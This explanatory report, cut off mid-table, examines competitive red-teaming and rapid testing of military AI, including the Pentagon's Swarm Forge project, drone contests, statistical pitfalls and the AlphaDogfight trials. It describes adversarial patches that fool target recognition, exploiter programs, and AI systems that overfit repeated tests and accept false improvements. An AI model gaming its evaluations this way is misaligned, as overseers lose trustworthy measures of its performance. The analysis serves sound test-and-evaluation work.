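# Competitive Red-Teaming and Rapid Testing of Military AI Systems

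## What competitive testing of military AI is and what it is meant to achieve

Competitive testing of military AI means putting AI-enabled weapons and decision tools against an opponent, in conditions that resemble combat, and comparing how well they do. These systems range from software that picks out vehicles in a drone's video to programs that help a headquarters write its orders. The opponent may be a human crew, a simulated enemy or a team of jammers. Organizers usually repeat the contest every few months and use the results to choose equipment, retrain people or change how a unit fights.

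The leading US project for this kind of testing is Swarm Forge. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War), ordered it in January 2026. A swarm is several uncrewed vehicles that coordinate over a network to carry out one task. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the project and holds recurring events at which companies fly their swarms in front of military users.

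### The basic terms

A red team is a group that plays the adversary to find weaknesses in a plan, a unit or a system. For example, a few officers and outside experts might read a draft plan for a river crossing, argue from the enemy's side about how they would wreck it, and give the commander a list of objections. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also counts people who play devil's advocate as red teams in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, because they too challenge an organization's norms. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended red teams to commanders in 2016 as a check on groupthink and complacency, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*.

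An opposing force also plays the enemy, but with troops in the field. The U.S. Army's *TTC Student Handbook* (2020) describes a "non-cooperative, free-thinking" adversary whose equipment and tactics combine those of several forces that soldiers might meet, rather than copying one country's army. At Saber Junction 25, an exercise in Germany in September 2025 with more than 7,000 participants from 15 nations, American soldiers dressed in black attacked the visiting units with blanks and mock artillery. Both sides wore laser gear that registered hits. Sergeant Ben Wills, one of the soldiers in black, says in Marquis's *Simulated Enemy, Real Pressure* (2025) that a unit alone in the woods with blanks can easily think it did well, and that the lasers correct that impression.

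AI red-teaming attacks the AI model itself. For example, an attacker might stick a printed pattern on a truck so that recognition software misidentifies it, though a person would still recognize the truck. Most such attacks have taken place in simulation or in controlled physical settings. For that reason, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, calls the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "largely unknown" in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*. It is funding a red team to attack such systems under operational conditions.

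In developmental testing, engineers check during design whether a system meets its specification. Suppose a drone's software must find tanks, and engineers run it on 1,000 labeled images not used in training, 200 of which show a tank. If it flags 240 images and 180 of those show a tank, its recall, the share of tank images it finds, is 180/200, or 90 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged images that show a tank, is 180/240, or 75 percent. The specification sets a minimum for each.

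For machine-learning systems, those two percentages are less informative to a buyer than they seem. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the reasons: outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can alter them, the models are often opaque, and their behavior depends in complicated ways on the training data. Developers also change these systems quickly, so a test result may soon apply only to a version that nobody uses. A system can also perform well on average but fail badly in some conditions. A drone with 90 percent recall overall might find almost nothing in snow, so the guidebook has testers look at worst-case performance, which it calls robustness, separately from the average.

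Operational testing checks whether a system works in its mission when ordinary military users operate it in realistic conditions. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether an item is effective and suitable for "typical military users". For the tank-finding drone, that would mean an infantry company with standard training flying it at dusk, in the rain, against camouflaged vehicles, while somebody jams the radio link. Congress also created a separate director for operational testing, who may not run developmental tests and who can report views directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval.

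The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from the director's office, applies this to AI. Testers must hold back an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and the teams that test survivability and lethality must try to poison and deceive the model. But the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Thirteen months after the manual took effect, Hegseth launched a set of projects that included a chatbot platform for the entire department.

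### How a competition differs from an acceptance test

In an ordinary acceptance test, the buyer checks whether one product meets the threshold set in a contract, and testing ends if it does.

In a competition, several entrants face the same task. CDAO chose 25 companies for a Swarm Forge event in June 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). The entrants then face an opponent, or at least hostile conditions. In contests run by the U.S. National Drone Association, a nonprofit, pilots fly under electronic warfare (the jamming or deceiving of radio links, radar and satellite navigation), clear rooms with drones and try to hit moving targets (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its ‘Top Drone’ competitions*).

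Competitors then receive a score, and their reward depends on it. The reward can be large, as in the Pentagon's contests for cheap attack drones, known as Gauntlets. Two companies scored highest in the second round, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from that round's winners, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

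The last difference is that competitive tests are repeated. CDAO plans its Swarm Forge events quarterly, and a company that loses one can return with a modified machine. But a competition score is relative, so a drone can beat weak competitors and still fall short of what a soldier needs. From the second round on, the score also partly reflects how well the companies studied the first.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

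Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) in a six-page memorandum dated 9 January 2026. He describes military AI as a race and orders seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration by users within six months. Three of them concern fighting. Agent Network covers AI agents for battle management and planning, and Ender's Foundry covers simulation. Swarm Forge's one-sentence mandate is to pair elite combat units with technology companies and have them compete, round after round, to find new ways of fighting "with and against" AI, try them out and spread the ones that work.

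Because of the word "against", half of that mandate is red-team work. If the project only taught American units to use swarms, they would have to learn about hostile swarms by facing them in combat.

Under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", Hegseth argues that small teams competing under transparent metrics gave the United States its lead in commercial AI, and that the Pentagon should work the same way. He wants continuous field experiments that put AI in operators' hands, bring feedback "within days not years" and end in "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". The analogy with industry is weaker than he suggests, because a software company learns within hours whether customers like a release, while a military unit in peacetime has no enemy to give it feedback and someone has to create a convincing stand-in.

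CDAO must devise four measures. The monthly report to the Deputy Secretary includes two of them, deployment velocity (roughly, how fast a capability reaches its users) and operational cycle time (the time from noticing a problem in use to fielding a changed system or tactic). Hegseth wants decisions about future funding and about which capabilities to retire to be based "principally" on the other two, system usage and mission impact. CDAO also ranks a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

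Usage is easy to count. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people in the department had tried GenAI.mil, its chatbot platform, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). A Pentagon official also told the newspaper that an Army corps had used the platform to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks, a task that normally takes nine to twelve months. This suggests some impact on speed, but it is an official's anecdote and does not show whether the orders were any good.

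Impact is much harder to measure for a swarm whose only missions so far have been staged. A program office could improve the other three metrics by fielding something quickly, updating it often and telling everyone to use it. None of the four metrics, as Hegseth names them, measures exploitability, which is how badly a system or tactic does against the opponent best suited to beat it.

Hegseth is open about the priority behind these choices, writing that the Pentagon has to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He estimates neither risk and doesn't define "alignment", which in AI research means that a system pursues the goals its makers intend, but in a government office can also mean that departments agree with one another. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was as categorical in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration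 Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*: "Speed defines victory in the AI era." Both men may be right, but the memorandum contains no evidence for this premise.

On the same premise, Hegseth wants the latest commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he created a monthly board to waive internal rules that slow such efforts. The 30-day rule means that a model may be replaced within weeks of being tested.

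### The data orders

People can learn little from a contest if they can't get its recordings afterward, so Hegseth ordered every part of the department to give CDAO, within 30 days, its current catalog of data at all classification levels, including what data it holds, which systems hold it and how to get access. CDAO may direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who resolves the dispute or refers it to the Deputy Secretary. A companion memorandum issued the same day turns the department's existing analytics system into a "War Data Platform" with standardized access for AI programs, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

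These orders shift the burden of proof onto whoever wants to withhold data, but they do less for the people who have to use it. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, argues in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the catalogs make data easy to find but don't make it compatible. When one service wants to retrain another's model or check it independently, it often finds that the two labeled or stored their data differently, and someone has to reformat everything first. This seriously slows a testing program that is meant to produce lessons within days.

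### Four aims, and where they collide

The first aim in Swarm Forge's mandate is to find tactics, the ways a unit uses its people and machines in a fight (official papers say "tactics, techniques and procedures", or TTPs). The CDAO's call for proposals, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), acknowledges that the United States lacks both the inventory and the doctrine to use cheap robots in large numbers. The CDAO's events, called Crucibles, are supposed to fix this by having operators, engineers and companies develop hardware, software and tactics together. The result should be a package of all three that a combat unit can take over within 90 days.

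The second aim is to choose suppliers, as the Gauntlets do. The law firm Holland & Knight told contractors to expect speed and experimentation to count as much as past performance.

The third aim is to train troops. This is the main purpose of Top Drone, a Pentagon contest for drone pilots that the U.S. National Drone Association now runs. The association's president, Nathan Ecelbarger, told Lawrence that the contest would be an objective "yardstick" of operators' skill, and that senior leaders would get the results privately so that units could fix their training, technology and tactics.

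The fourth aim, exposing weaknesses, is the traditional job of red teams and has the least institutional support. Courtney points out that neither Hegseth nor Congress has made adversarial red-teaming a required phase of AI model testing, so a system could pass its performance tests and still be easy to fool. The Department of Defense manual requires such attacks in survivability and lethality testing, but for tests of the model on its own, it lists them only among the things testers may examine.

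One event can serve all four aims only up to a point. A contest to pick a supplier needs a fixed task and equal conditions, or the losers will have good reason to complain. Finding a tactic requires people to try odd things, fail and try again, but a company competing for an order has a strong incentive to fly a safe, rehearsed routine. It also has a motive to hide its best tactics from rivals and its worst faults from the judges. This tension was apparent in the plans for the June event. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reports that CDAO expected the event to narrow the field for contract awards, and that its solicitation did not explicitly address how Swarm Forge would work out doctrine.

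CDAO's standard task is "Find, Fix, Finish", military shorthand for locating, tracking and destroying a target. Companies may also propose other uses, such as deception or defense against drones, which the office promises to assess individually. Allowing these proposals helps with discovery but makes scores harder to compare, so the conflict between those two aims has to be handled in the judging.

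Hegseth wants elite units in Swarm Forge, and they are probably the right ones for inventing tactics. But the legal definition of an operational test specifies typical users, so a swarm that works for hand-picked operators at a Crucible has not yet been shown to work for an ordinary battalion.

### The loop

Organizers use the same loop whatever their aim: they field a system, observe what happens, change the system or the tactic, and test again. A rough formula shows why they care so much about the loop's speed. If the enemy needs *a* days to counter each new tactic, and the unit needs *c* days to field a replacement once the counter appears, the unit has a working tactic for a share *a*/(*a* + *c*) of the time. When *a* is 30 and *c* is 90, that share is one quarter. Reducing *c* to 10 raises it to three quarters.

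The arithmetic depends on every replacement working, which only the retest can establish. But CDAO tests swarms only once a quarter, while Hegseth wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of release. The software of a system that runs on such a model could change three times between one Crucible and the next. Courtney also notes that the monthly reports focus more on new capabilities than on fielded ones whose performance has begun to decline. He proposes automatic monitoring of every fielded AI system and quarterly joint testing reviews for everything the seven projects produce.

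## What a competition can show in principle: theory and statistics

A fair contest with honest judges can still mislead buyers who rely on its results. The reasons are mostly statistical, and they apply to both chess leagues and quarterly swarm trials.

### Tactics that beat one another in a circle

In a hypothetical contest, each unit uses one of three tactics: a radio-linked drone swarm (A), a battery of guns (B) or a jammer (C). The swarm overwhelms the guns, the guns find the jammer by its transmissions and destroy it, and the jammer cuts the swarm's links. Each tactic wins its favorable match-up 80 percent of the time, and two units with the same tactic are equally likely to win. A quarter of the units use A, half use B and a quarter use C.

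| Tactic | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average in this field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (swarm) | 50% | 80% | 20% | 57.5% |
| B (guns) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| C (jammer) | 80% | 20% | 50% | 42.5% |

The swarm (A) ranks first because so many entrants brought guns, but it loses 80 percent of its fights with the jammer (C), which ranks last. A buyer who chose by average score would field the swarm, drop the jammer and overlook the swarm's main weakness, which an enemy with the same table would exploit by buying jammers.

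Exploitability measures this. It is the result a perfect player could guarantee minus the result the tactic gets against its "best response", the opponent best suited to beat it. A perfect player could guarantee 50 percent here because both sides have the same options, so A's exploitability is 50 − 20 = 30 points. B and C are just as exploitable, although their averages are lower. A unit that switched unpredictably among the three, using each a third of the time, would win half its fights against any opponent and have an exploitability of zero.

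The averages also depend on who enters. If 60 percent of entrants copy the swarm at the next event and the rest split evenly between guns and jammers, A falls to 50 percent and C leads with 62. Elo ratings, which chess players use, have the same flaw, as *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Its remedy is Nash averaging, which weights opponents by how often they would appear in optimal play. In the example, each tactic gets a weight of one third and all three tie at 50 percent, which is correct but of little use for choosing among them.

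How often such circles occur depends on the game. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proves that games such as Go and StarCraft contain very long ones, and places them mostly at middling levels of skill, like the thick part of a top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in records of human games. Among very strong players, then, the better one should usually win whatever the style. But *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) reports that circles often arise when players move at the same time or cannot see everything. Both conditions are normal in combat. Swarm tactics are also new, so most of them are probably still at the middling levels where circles are common.

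### Why the opponent should adapt

More fights against the same opponent would not reveal a weakness like A's. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), an entrant can win by exploiting the quirks of a fixed enemy and still be easy for others to beat. Drone software trained against scripted opponents typically copes badly with new tactics, according to *AgilePE* (2026), a paper on drones that chase one another. So a test of exploitability has to hold the system fixed and let the opponent change.

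*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) estimates how exploitable a game-playing program is by freezing it and training a second program only to beat it. The second program's winnings are the estimate. In a small poker game, one program lost 0.72 chips a game to a near-optimal opponent, but an opponent tailored to it could have won 2.39. That made it slightly more exploitable than a player who acted at random. The team also trained its own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, and a second program trained with the same method learned to exploit it.

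Success in a tournament offers a program little protection against opponents designed to exploit it. Timbers and colleagues report that an older, simpler search method could exploit a surprising number of winners of the annual computer poker competition. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), opponents trained as exploiters succeeded about 94 percent of the time against Street Fighter programs that had learned by playing a league of rivals.

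People can also act as the exploiter. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) tested a program for the board game Diplomacy by having experts each play repeatedly against six copies of it, because a good average score against human players doesn't show how they would adapt once they knew the program.

A system may have a weakness even if a red team fails to find one. In a larger poker game, Timbers and colleagues tested both search methods on simple players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. The older method found only 65 percent of the weakness of a player who acted at random, and their own method found 69 percent of the weakness of a player who always called.

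They also point out that exploitability alone can be an unfair measure, because a strong chess player who loses to one brilliant line gets the same score as a player who always resigns. They therefore suggest measuring how much training the exploiter needed. A military red team can similarly record how many days it needed to find an exploit, as an estimate of how long an enemy would need to counter a new tactic. That estimate is half of the loop arithmetic given earlier.

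A repeated contest can also cycle among the same few designs. If entrants prepare each quarter to beat the last champion, jammers might replace swarms, guns replace jammers, and swarms replace guns. Each champion could beat its predecessor 80 percent of the time, yet after three rounds nobody would have improved. Programs that train against themselves have the same problem, and *AgilePE* describes one remedy, which is to keep a pool of past opponents. Organizers could do the same by bringing back former winners.

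A new weapon that beats almost everything changes less than one might expect. In Lohn (2026), *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, one player gets an extra move that beats rock and paper and loses only to scissors, which raises that player's chance of winning from 50 to only 55.6 percent. The opponent now plays scissors more often, so the holder gains mainly by playing more rock, four times in nine instead of three in nine. The holder plays dynamite only one time in three, as often as paper before. Usage, one of the two measures on which Hegseth wants to base funding, would therefore not reflect most of such a weapon's value.

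### What a clean record proves

Suppose a drone completes all ten of its test sorties. If its true reliability is *p*, the chance of ten successes in a row is *p*^10. The conventional lower bound on *p* is the value at which such a run would happen 5 percent of the time. For *n* trials without a failure, setting *p*^*n* = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten trials that is about 74 percent, so a drone that fails one time in four could plausibly have a perfect record. By this standard, it takes 59 trials without a failure to show 95 percent reliability and 299 to show 99 percent. If one trial fails, it takes 93 trials to show 95 percent.

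In reliability testing, testers often accept a 20 percent risk of passing a substandard system, according to *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing* (Roltsch, 2025). Accepting that risk reduces the required number of trials from 59 to 32. Courtney notes that each service's test authority sets its own sample sizes and accepted statistical methods, so a pass in the Air Force's evaluation carries no formal weight with the Navy's test authority.

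The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble combat. Ten flights over one field on one calm afternoon show very little about how a system performs in wind.

Comparing two drones takes more flights than checking one. If their true success rates are 80 and 70 percent and each flies 20 sorties, the standard error of the observed difference is about 14 points, larger than the true 10-point difference. The worse drone will match or beat the better one nearly 30 percent of the time.

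### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose 23 companies enter drones that each have a true success rate of 80 percent, and each drone flies 80 sorties. Luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 80), or about 4.5 percentage points. The highest of 23 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so on average the top drone will score about 88 to 89 percent and the bottom one about 71, a gap of some 17 points between equally reliable drones.

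Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It shrinks when the entrants' true success rates differ, because the top scorer is then more likely to be the best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates it as the standard deviation of the measured scores, times the 1.9, times the share of their variance that is noise. If true success rates vary as much as the noise does, the winner's score is about 6 points too high, compared with 8.6 when all the entrants are equal.

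Public rankings of language models overstate the top score even with far more trials than any drone contest can run. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 benchmarks and estimated that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The paper could not confidently separate the top 13 of the 173 models listed.

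The correction to the winning score uses resampling. It repeatedly draws a smaller random set of tasks, ranks the models on that set, and measures how far the new winner's score exceeds its score on the full set. It then scales that excess down to account for the larger size of the full test. In a check that chose winners on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half, the raw winning scores were off by 2.38 points on average and the corrected ones by 0.73.

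A contest organizer can correct the overstatement of the winner's performance more simply by flying the winner again and counting only the new sorties. Flying more sorties in the original contest also helps, but halving the overstatement takes four times as many. Treating the top few entrants as tied and buying from several of them costs less and keeps more tactics in the inventory.

### The price of testing every update

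All of these figures apply only to the version that flew. The Department of Defense tells testers in its developmental testing guidebook that a deliberate change to a model may require them to revalidate and reaccredit it, and perhaps to recertify that it complies with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It also tells them to plan to keep test teams and equipment that a conventional program would cut back after fielding.

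A changed model is partly a new system, so retesting after each update quickly adds up. If a developer updates a drone's software every 45 days and testers want 59 clean trials each time, eight updates a year would need 472 trials. Monthly updates would need 708.

Even that understates the number of trials needed, because each test carries a 5 percent risk of passing a system that falls short. If all eight updates were just below the 95 percent standard, the chance that at least one would pass is 34 percent. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) explains that the guarantee becomes worthless over an endless series of tests at a constant risk level. Its method, Dejavu, sets a limit on total risk for the system's whole life and allocates it in portions. Simply dividing one year's 5 percent risk equally among eight updates raises the requirement to 99 failure-free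 trials each, or 792 a year.

Comparing the new version with the old one by score brings back the winner's curse. Suppose an update makes a drone 3 points worse and the test has a standard error of 3 points. The update will look like an improvement about one time in six, and in those cases the apparent gain will average about 1.6 points.

### Reusing earlier data

Statisticians respond to this arithmetic by noting that testers don't have to start from zero each time. In Bayesian methods, testers begin with a prior, a distribution that sums up what they already believe about a system's reliability, and revise it as results come in. Results from the previous version can supply the prior, so the guidebook tells testers to retain test data from the entire development history.

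For example, testers might carry over half of the evidence behind the previous version. If that evidence was worth 59 clean trials, the update starts with the equivalent of 29.5 and needs about 30 new trials to reach 59. With the same rule for every update, the yearly total falls from 472 trials to 240. Carrying over 90 percent of the evidence leaves only six new trials per update. Whether these reductions are justified depends on how similar the two versions are. If an update lowered the drone's reliability to 90 percent without the testers noticing, the drone would still get through 59 trials without a failure 0.2 percent of the time, 30 trials 4 percent of the time and six trials 53 percent of the time.

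*Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (National Research Council, 2006) gives the example of a weapon developed in stages that gains night vision between one stage and the next. Testers can rely on their earlier comparison of sun and rain, and should spend most new trials comparing day and night. When an AI model is retrained, engineers often can't tell which abilities the retraining left unchanged, so testers may have no earlier comparison they can rely on.

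*Bayesian Methods*, guidance from the Pentagon's director of operational testing (DOT&E), allows earlier data of any type if testers weight it by its relevance, but forbids priors so strong that the new trials could hardly change the conclusion. *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (Krometis, Provost and colleagues, 2025) tried several such approaches on developmental and operational data from the Army's Stryker vehicles. It found the approach promising but stressed that testers must be able to justify their assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a more cautious variant, in which the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior that fits them, and uses the most pessimistic result.

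Sequential testing also saves trials by letting testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It began in ballistics testing for the American military, which now underuses it, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Case Study on Applying Sequential Analyses in Operational Testing*. Suppose testers want to know whether a drone succeeds 95 percent or 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of error either way. After every flight they update the odds between the two rates. A success shifts the odds slightly toward the higher rate, and a failure shifts them strongly toward the lower one. Eighteen straight successes end the test with a pass, while three failures in the first ten flights end it with a rejection.

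The method is now spreading to AI. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies it to models in batches, which slightly lowers the chance of detecting a real difference. For IT systems, Roltsch found that sequential and Bayesian tests were 40 to 60 percent shorter than traditional ones. With the same reduction, the drone's 472 trials a year would fall to roughly 190 to 280, still a heavy load for a unit that has to launch real aircraft.

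*AgentAssay* (2026) combines the two ideas by starting a sequential test of an AI agent from the results of an earlier version. Its error guarantees hold only if the two versions' pass rates differ by no more than half of the smallest difference the test is meant to detect. The retest was supposed to establish whether they are that close, so testers need outside evidence, such as a large simulated comparison of the two versions. If they use a simulation, the guarantees depend on the simulator.

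### When entrants learn the test

When organizers repeat a contest, entrants learn about the contest as well as about fighting. They tune their machines to the layout of the course, the appearance of the targets and the frequencies the jammers use. This overfitting raises scores under the conditions the organizers reuse but may not improve performance elsewhere.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often AI systems that improve themselves accept false improvements. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classification program in each of 200 rounds, and the same test examples decided which changes to keep in every round. They then checked the kept changes on 50,000 examples that had played no part in the process. Under the worst of the existing selection methods, 20.7 percent of the accepted improvements were false.

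Sun and colleagues trace such errors to three sources. Picking the best of several candidates favors lucky ones, and testing many times makes a lucky result more likely. Organizers could correct for both by counting the tests. The third source is harder to remove because later candidates are built on feedback from the same test and gradually come to fit it. Their remedy is to tell the system only whether a change was accepted, not its scores, and to require stronger evidence as the rounds go on. False acceptances fell to zero, and final performance stayed within 0.04 points of the best alternative.

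That remedy suits a supplier contest but would defeat the purpose of a Crucible, where companies are supposed to learn why they lost. Organizers can separate teaching from judging by giving entrants full data from practice events and judging them on conditions they have never seen. The Pentagon's rule that testers hold back an independent data set follows the same logic, but the set is no longer hidden once entrants receive detailed feedback on it.

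Rewards distort a measure even when nobody has seen the test before. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose a contest scores hits per launch, and a drone hits 90 percent of the time on 60 easy sorties and 40 percent of the time on 20 hard, windy ones, averaging 77.5 percent. If crews may cancel a launch when the wind picks up, they can skip the hard sorties and score 90 percent with the same drone. Organizers can prevent this by counting canceled flights as misses, but entrants will then look for other gaps in the scoring rules.

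A red team that adapts makes it harder for entrants to succeed by memorizing their opponent. But scores from different quarters then no longer measure the same thing, and a rise may only mean that the red team was weaker. Organizers can keep a small set of secret, unchanging tasks for comparison over time and leave the red team free in everything else.

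## Simulated tournaments and trials of humans against machines

Simulation makes the trial counts in the last section practical. If a computer ran 1,000 copies of a five-minute air fight at ten times normal speed, it would complete 120,000 fights an hour. The 708 trials a year that monthly updates would require would take half a minute.

The computer also records every position, shot and radio message. To find out why one side lost, an analyst can return to the second minute of the fight, change a single turn and rerun the rest a thousand times, which is impossible on a real range. Pilots can also try maneuvers that would kill people if they went wrong in real aircraft. This makes simulators useful for finding new tactics. But a simulator contains only what its programmers put in, and a program that learns by trial and error will exploit errors in the simulator as readily as the enemy's mistakes.

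### How programmers build a simulated opponent

The oldest kind of computer opponent follows fixed rules, such as launching missiles whenever a ship comes within 100 miles. Players soon learn the rules and stay just beyond that distance.

In self-play, a program learns by fighting copies of itself. In an air combat simulator, a neural network receives the positions and speeds of both aircraft and returns control commands several times a second. Its first commands are nearly random. After each batch of fights, the training software makes the choices that led to wins more likely and the ones that led to losses less likely, and the updated network then fights a copy of itself. Nobody has to show it how to fly, but it practices only against opponents that fly as it does.

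In 2019 DeepMind used a league to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The league's main players trained against one another, against stored copies of earlier versions and against "exploiters", programs trained to find the main players' flaws. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players. The exploiters were in effect a red team inside the training process, but league training can still leave weaknesses for new exploiters to find, as the Street Fighter programs showed.

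Game-theoretic search aims for play that no opponent can exploit. One common method keeps a running total of regrets, updated after every round, which measure how much better each alternative would have done. In the earlier example of swarm, guns and jammer, suppose the program picks the swarm against a jammer and has a 20 percent chance of winning. Guns would have had an 80 percent chance and a jammer 50 percent, so the program adds a regret of 60 points for guns and 30 for the jammer. In the next round it picks guns with probability two-thirds and the jammer with probability one-third, in proportion to these regrets. If two such programs play each other for long enough, their average choices approach an equal mix of the three, which no opponent can exploit.

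Larger games have too many positions for this, so the program computes a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and a more detailed one for each situation as it arises. Libratus, a poker program that Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals this way over 120,000 hands in 2017. Each night it also computed better responses to the bet sizes the professionals had used against it. Sandholm later founded Strategy Robot, a company that applies such methods to military problems.

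### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 DARPA invited eight teams to train programs to fly a simulated F-16. It wanted to attract AI developers to its Air Combat Evolution program, which aimed to automate dogfighting, and to convince fighter pilots that the idea deserved their attention. The teams came from Lockheed Martin (which builds the F-16), Georgia Tech's research institute, Heron Systems, SoarTech, PhysicsAI, Perspecta Labs, EpiSys Science and Aurora Flight Sciences. They had less than a year, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), and the smallest team had four people.

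The teams met in October 2019 and January 2020, and again for the final, which Johns Hopkins APL, a university research laboratory, hosted online from 18 to 20 August 2020. The programs first flew against five opponents that the laboratory had built (Host, *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*). They then fought one another, and the best four went on to semifinals. Heron, which had 30 employees at the time, won (The War Zone, *AI claims flawless victory going undefeated in digital dogfight*, 2020). Lockheed Martin's program, the runner-up, used several networks, each trained for its own style of attack, and another network that chose among them during the fight.

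Heron's program then won all five fights against an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who flew in a virtual reality headset. By the formula for trials without a failure, this result supports a true win rate of at least 55 percent against that pilot under those rules.

The rules favored the machine. The simulator gave the program the exact position, speed and heading of its opponent at every moment. A real pilot has to find the enemy by looking over a shoulder while turning at several times the force of gravity, and then guess what the other aircraft will do. The program was also unaffected by g-forces, and a collision could not harm it. The aircraft carried only guns.

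Heron's program often flew almost straight at its opponent and fired just before the two jets passed. American training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the danger of collision, so Banger had little practice defending against them. He changed his approach in the last fight and survived longer, but still lost. DARPA credits the program with "aggressive and precise maneuvers" that he could not match.

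That tactic could be a real discovery that human pilots had ruled out for safety in training. It could also depend on perfect information, since hitting a jet head-on in a fraction of a second requires knowing exactly where it is. DARPA could have distinguished the two by repeating the fights with errors added to the program's data, such as random shifts of a few dozen feet in the enemy's reported position. If the head-on wins had disappeared, that would have suggested the tactic depended on the simulator.

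Recordings did help the developers find faults. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president of research, told Janes that the company replayed its program's flights in an analysis tool and debriefed after missions, much as a squadron would (*Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*).

### From the simulator to a real jet

DARPA next tested whether such programs would work in the air. It used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California flies to imitate other aircraft. AI agents first controlled it in December 2022, with safety pilots aboard who could take over. DARPA reported no major problems, but it found some differences from the simulations, as it had expected.

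Engineers then adapted the software between flights, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DARPA's April 2024 announcement. That September, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, first from defensive positions, then from offensive ones and finally nose to nose. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while an agent flew it.

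DARPA did not disclose who won the 2023 fights, so they are poor evidence that the 5–0 result in simulation would hold in real aircraft. The fights do show that an agent trained in simulation can safely maneuver a real fighter close to another aircraft, though only after months of repairs.

The Test Pilot School has since begun fitting the X-62A with a modern radar so that an agent can act on what the aircraft itself detects, including errors and gaps. DARPA's successor program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, covers fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. At those distances, neither side knows exactly where the other is, so giving agents perfect information, as in 2020, would be even less realistic.

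### Human and machine battle planners

The Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) test software that helps battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Companies and an Air Force coding team spend about two weeks building tools, and crews then work through simulated problems. The Air Force ran three of these experiments in 2025.

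| Experiment | Task | Teams building tools | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable against an object | 5 | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon system for a target | 7 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Machine errors on par with human errors |
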